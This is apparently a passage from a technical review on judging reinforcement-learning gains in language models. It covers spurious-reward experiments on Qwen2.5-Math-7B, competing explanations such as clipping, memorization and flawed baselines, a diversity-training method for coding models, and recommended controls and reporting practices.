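The strongest evidence that a measured gain can come from the starting model is an experiment in which the reward contained no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

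| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same random and incorrect rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward.

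The spread of rewards across answers can't explain the gain from training on rewards assigned by coin toss. These rewards do vary, but right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a high one, so reweighting answers by reward doesn't change accuracy on average.

Shao and colleagues attributed part of the gain to how Qwen solves problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

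A prompt could produce a similar gain without any training. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no useful tendency to solve problems with Python that the prompt could amplify.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes common behaviour more common. With clipping, PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set factor, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without exceeding 100%, so clipping never limits its increases, but it does stop its decreases at 72%. Random rewards therefore tend to favour tokens that are already likely. Without clipping, training on random rewards gave no reliable improvement, with gains or losses depending on the random seed.

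Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived bounds on the bias from clipping and concluded that this bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They found that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models.

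Another explanation for Qwen's gains is that its training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems this way on LiveMathBench, a newer test. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable. The researchers conclude from this that Qwen's mathematical ability does not explain the gains. But long arithmetic expressions are unlike competition problems, so skills that random rewards bring out on competition problems might not help with the arithmetic.

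*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as well, but none in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, it reports only a marginal improvement, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This looks more like a general change in how the model presents its solutions than recall of particular answers.

Some of the measured gain may not have required training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than the developers or standardized evaluations did. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction would have recovered much of the difference. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly. Wu and colleagues observed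 the same problem with Qwen's base models, whose scores dropped sharply when tested with the official chat template. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the scores back to what they were without the template.

The effect can also depend on the training prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, and the result depended on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

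*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the cause still open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The cause matters less for comparing gains than having a control does. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A model that gained 10 points from correct rewards and nothing from random ones would have a smaller total gain but would have benefited more from the information in the reward. Subtracting the 21.4 points gained with random rewards is only a rough correction, because correct rewards might have produced some of the same points in a different way.

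### When less varied models gain more

A method that increases variety can reverse the expected relationship. Fithian and colleagues instructed a model to write five solutions to each coding problem in sequence, making each different from the earlier ones. They then trained the model on every solution as if the model had written that solution without seeing the others. They used no reward or correctness check.

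For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points on three coding benchmarks. Training on five independently sampled solutions changed it by between −3.4 and +1.8 points. First-attempt accuracy fell by about two points on two of the benchmarks and by more than six on the third.

The researchers repeated the procedure on nine instruction-tuned models and measured how much each model's working programs had varied in structure beforehand. Models whose programs varied less gained more in pass@100 on HumanEval+. Initial variety explained 65% of the variation in gains (p = 0.0088), and each 0.1 reduction in variety, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a gain about 6.1 points larger (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 10.2). The six models with the least variety gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points, while models whose programs were already fairly varied didn't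 benefit.

This doesn't conflict with the theory of selection, because preference fine-tuning uses existing differences between candidates to improve a typical answer, whereas this method creates differences that were missing. The gain is also in coverage, which has more room to increase when a model's answers are repetitive. But nine models are a small sample, and the less varied ones may also have started with lower pass@100, which would leave them more room to improve.

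Fithian and colleagues suggest that applying reinforcement learning after their method could turn the extra coverage into better first attempts, but they haven't tested this. If it works, the models with the least varied outputs might gain the most from the two stages together, although they would gain the least from reinforcement learning alone.

### What a comparison should report

A comparison should begin with the distribution of rewards over each starting model's answers to each prompt. In the example at the start of this section, dividing each gain by the reward spread gives 1.77 for both models, so the selection method worked equally well on both, and the fourfold difference in gains came from the spread of the candidates' rewards. The models' average rewards before selection also matter. If the uniform model had started 2 units higher, it would still be better after selection, despite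 its smaller gain.

A comparison should also include the best-of-N curve (the gain at several values of N), because the gains of models with equal spreads can diverge as N grows. For example, a model that gives one ordinary answer 99% of the time and an answer 2.5 units better the other 1% has the same spread as the uniform model. The first model gains less with 16 samples (0.35 against 0.44) but more with 100 (1.56 against 0.63).

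We can also use this curve to judge how well training worked. Suppose a training run raises the varied model's reward by 0.9 and the uniform model's by 0.4. The varied model has achieved about half the gain that best-of-16 would give, and the uniform model about nine tenths, so by this measure the training worked better on the uniform model even though its reward rose less.

The KL divergence measures how far each model moved to achieve its gain. With the exact solution at $\beta = 1$, the varied model gains 1 and the uniform model gains 0.06, a ratio of 16. Much of this difference arises because the varied model moved 0.5 nats and the uniform model only 0.03. At equal KL divergence, the ratio of gains is 4. The uniform model could also gain 1, but it would have to move 8 nats.

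The report should name the reward model and estimate its errors. Suppose the scores contain random errors with a spread of 0.5, independent of quality. Under best-of-16, the results become:

| | Varied model | Uniform model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain with perfect scores | 1.77 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Rise in score with errors | 1.97 | 0.99 | 2 |
| True gain with errors | 1.58 | 0.20 | 8 |

A paper that reported only the reward model's score would show the varied model gaining twice as much, when it really gained eight times as much. Comparing spreads from different studies also requires a common scale. Gui and colleagues note that preferences alone determine only the order of rewards, but fitting the scores to human choices under the Bradley-Terry model would provide such a scale.

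Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary because noise can easily hide small gains. If gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single run of the uniform model has a 7% chance of showing no gain, while a single run of the varied model would almost always show one. Averaging four runs reduces the uniform model's chance to 0.2%. Averaging also helps when measuring gains on individual problems. In Duan's results for the Qwen model, the effect shared between runs explains 36% of the variation in one run's gains, but about 82% of the variation in an average over eight runs.

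The experiments with uninformative rewards suggest three further checks to separate improvements in quality from other effects. Testing the starting model with its best prompt format would account for better formatting, using problems newer than the model would account for memorized answers, and running a control with random rewards would account for side effects of the algorithm.

Even with these measurements, some explanations remain hard to separate. Real models with different spreads usually differ in average quality too, and a reward model may be more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Models may also differ in how well learning from one prompt carries over to another, which the measurements don't capture. Two models from different families differ in data, size and earlier fine-tuning, so we can't conclude from a larger gain in the more varied model that variety was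 the cause.
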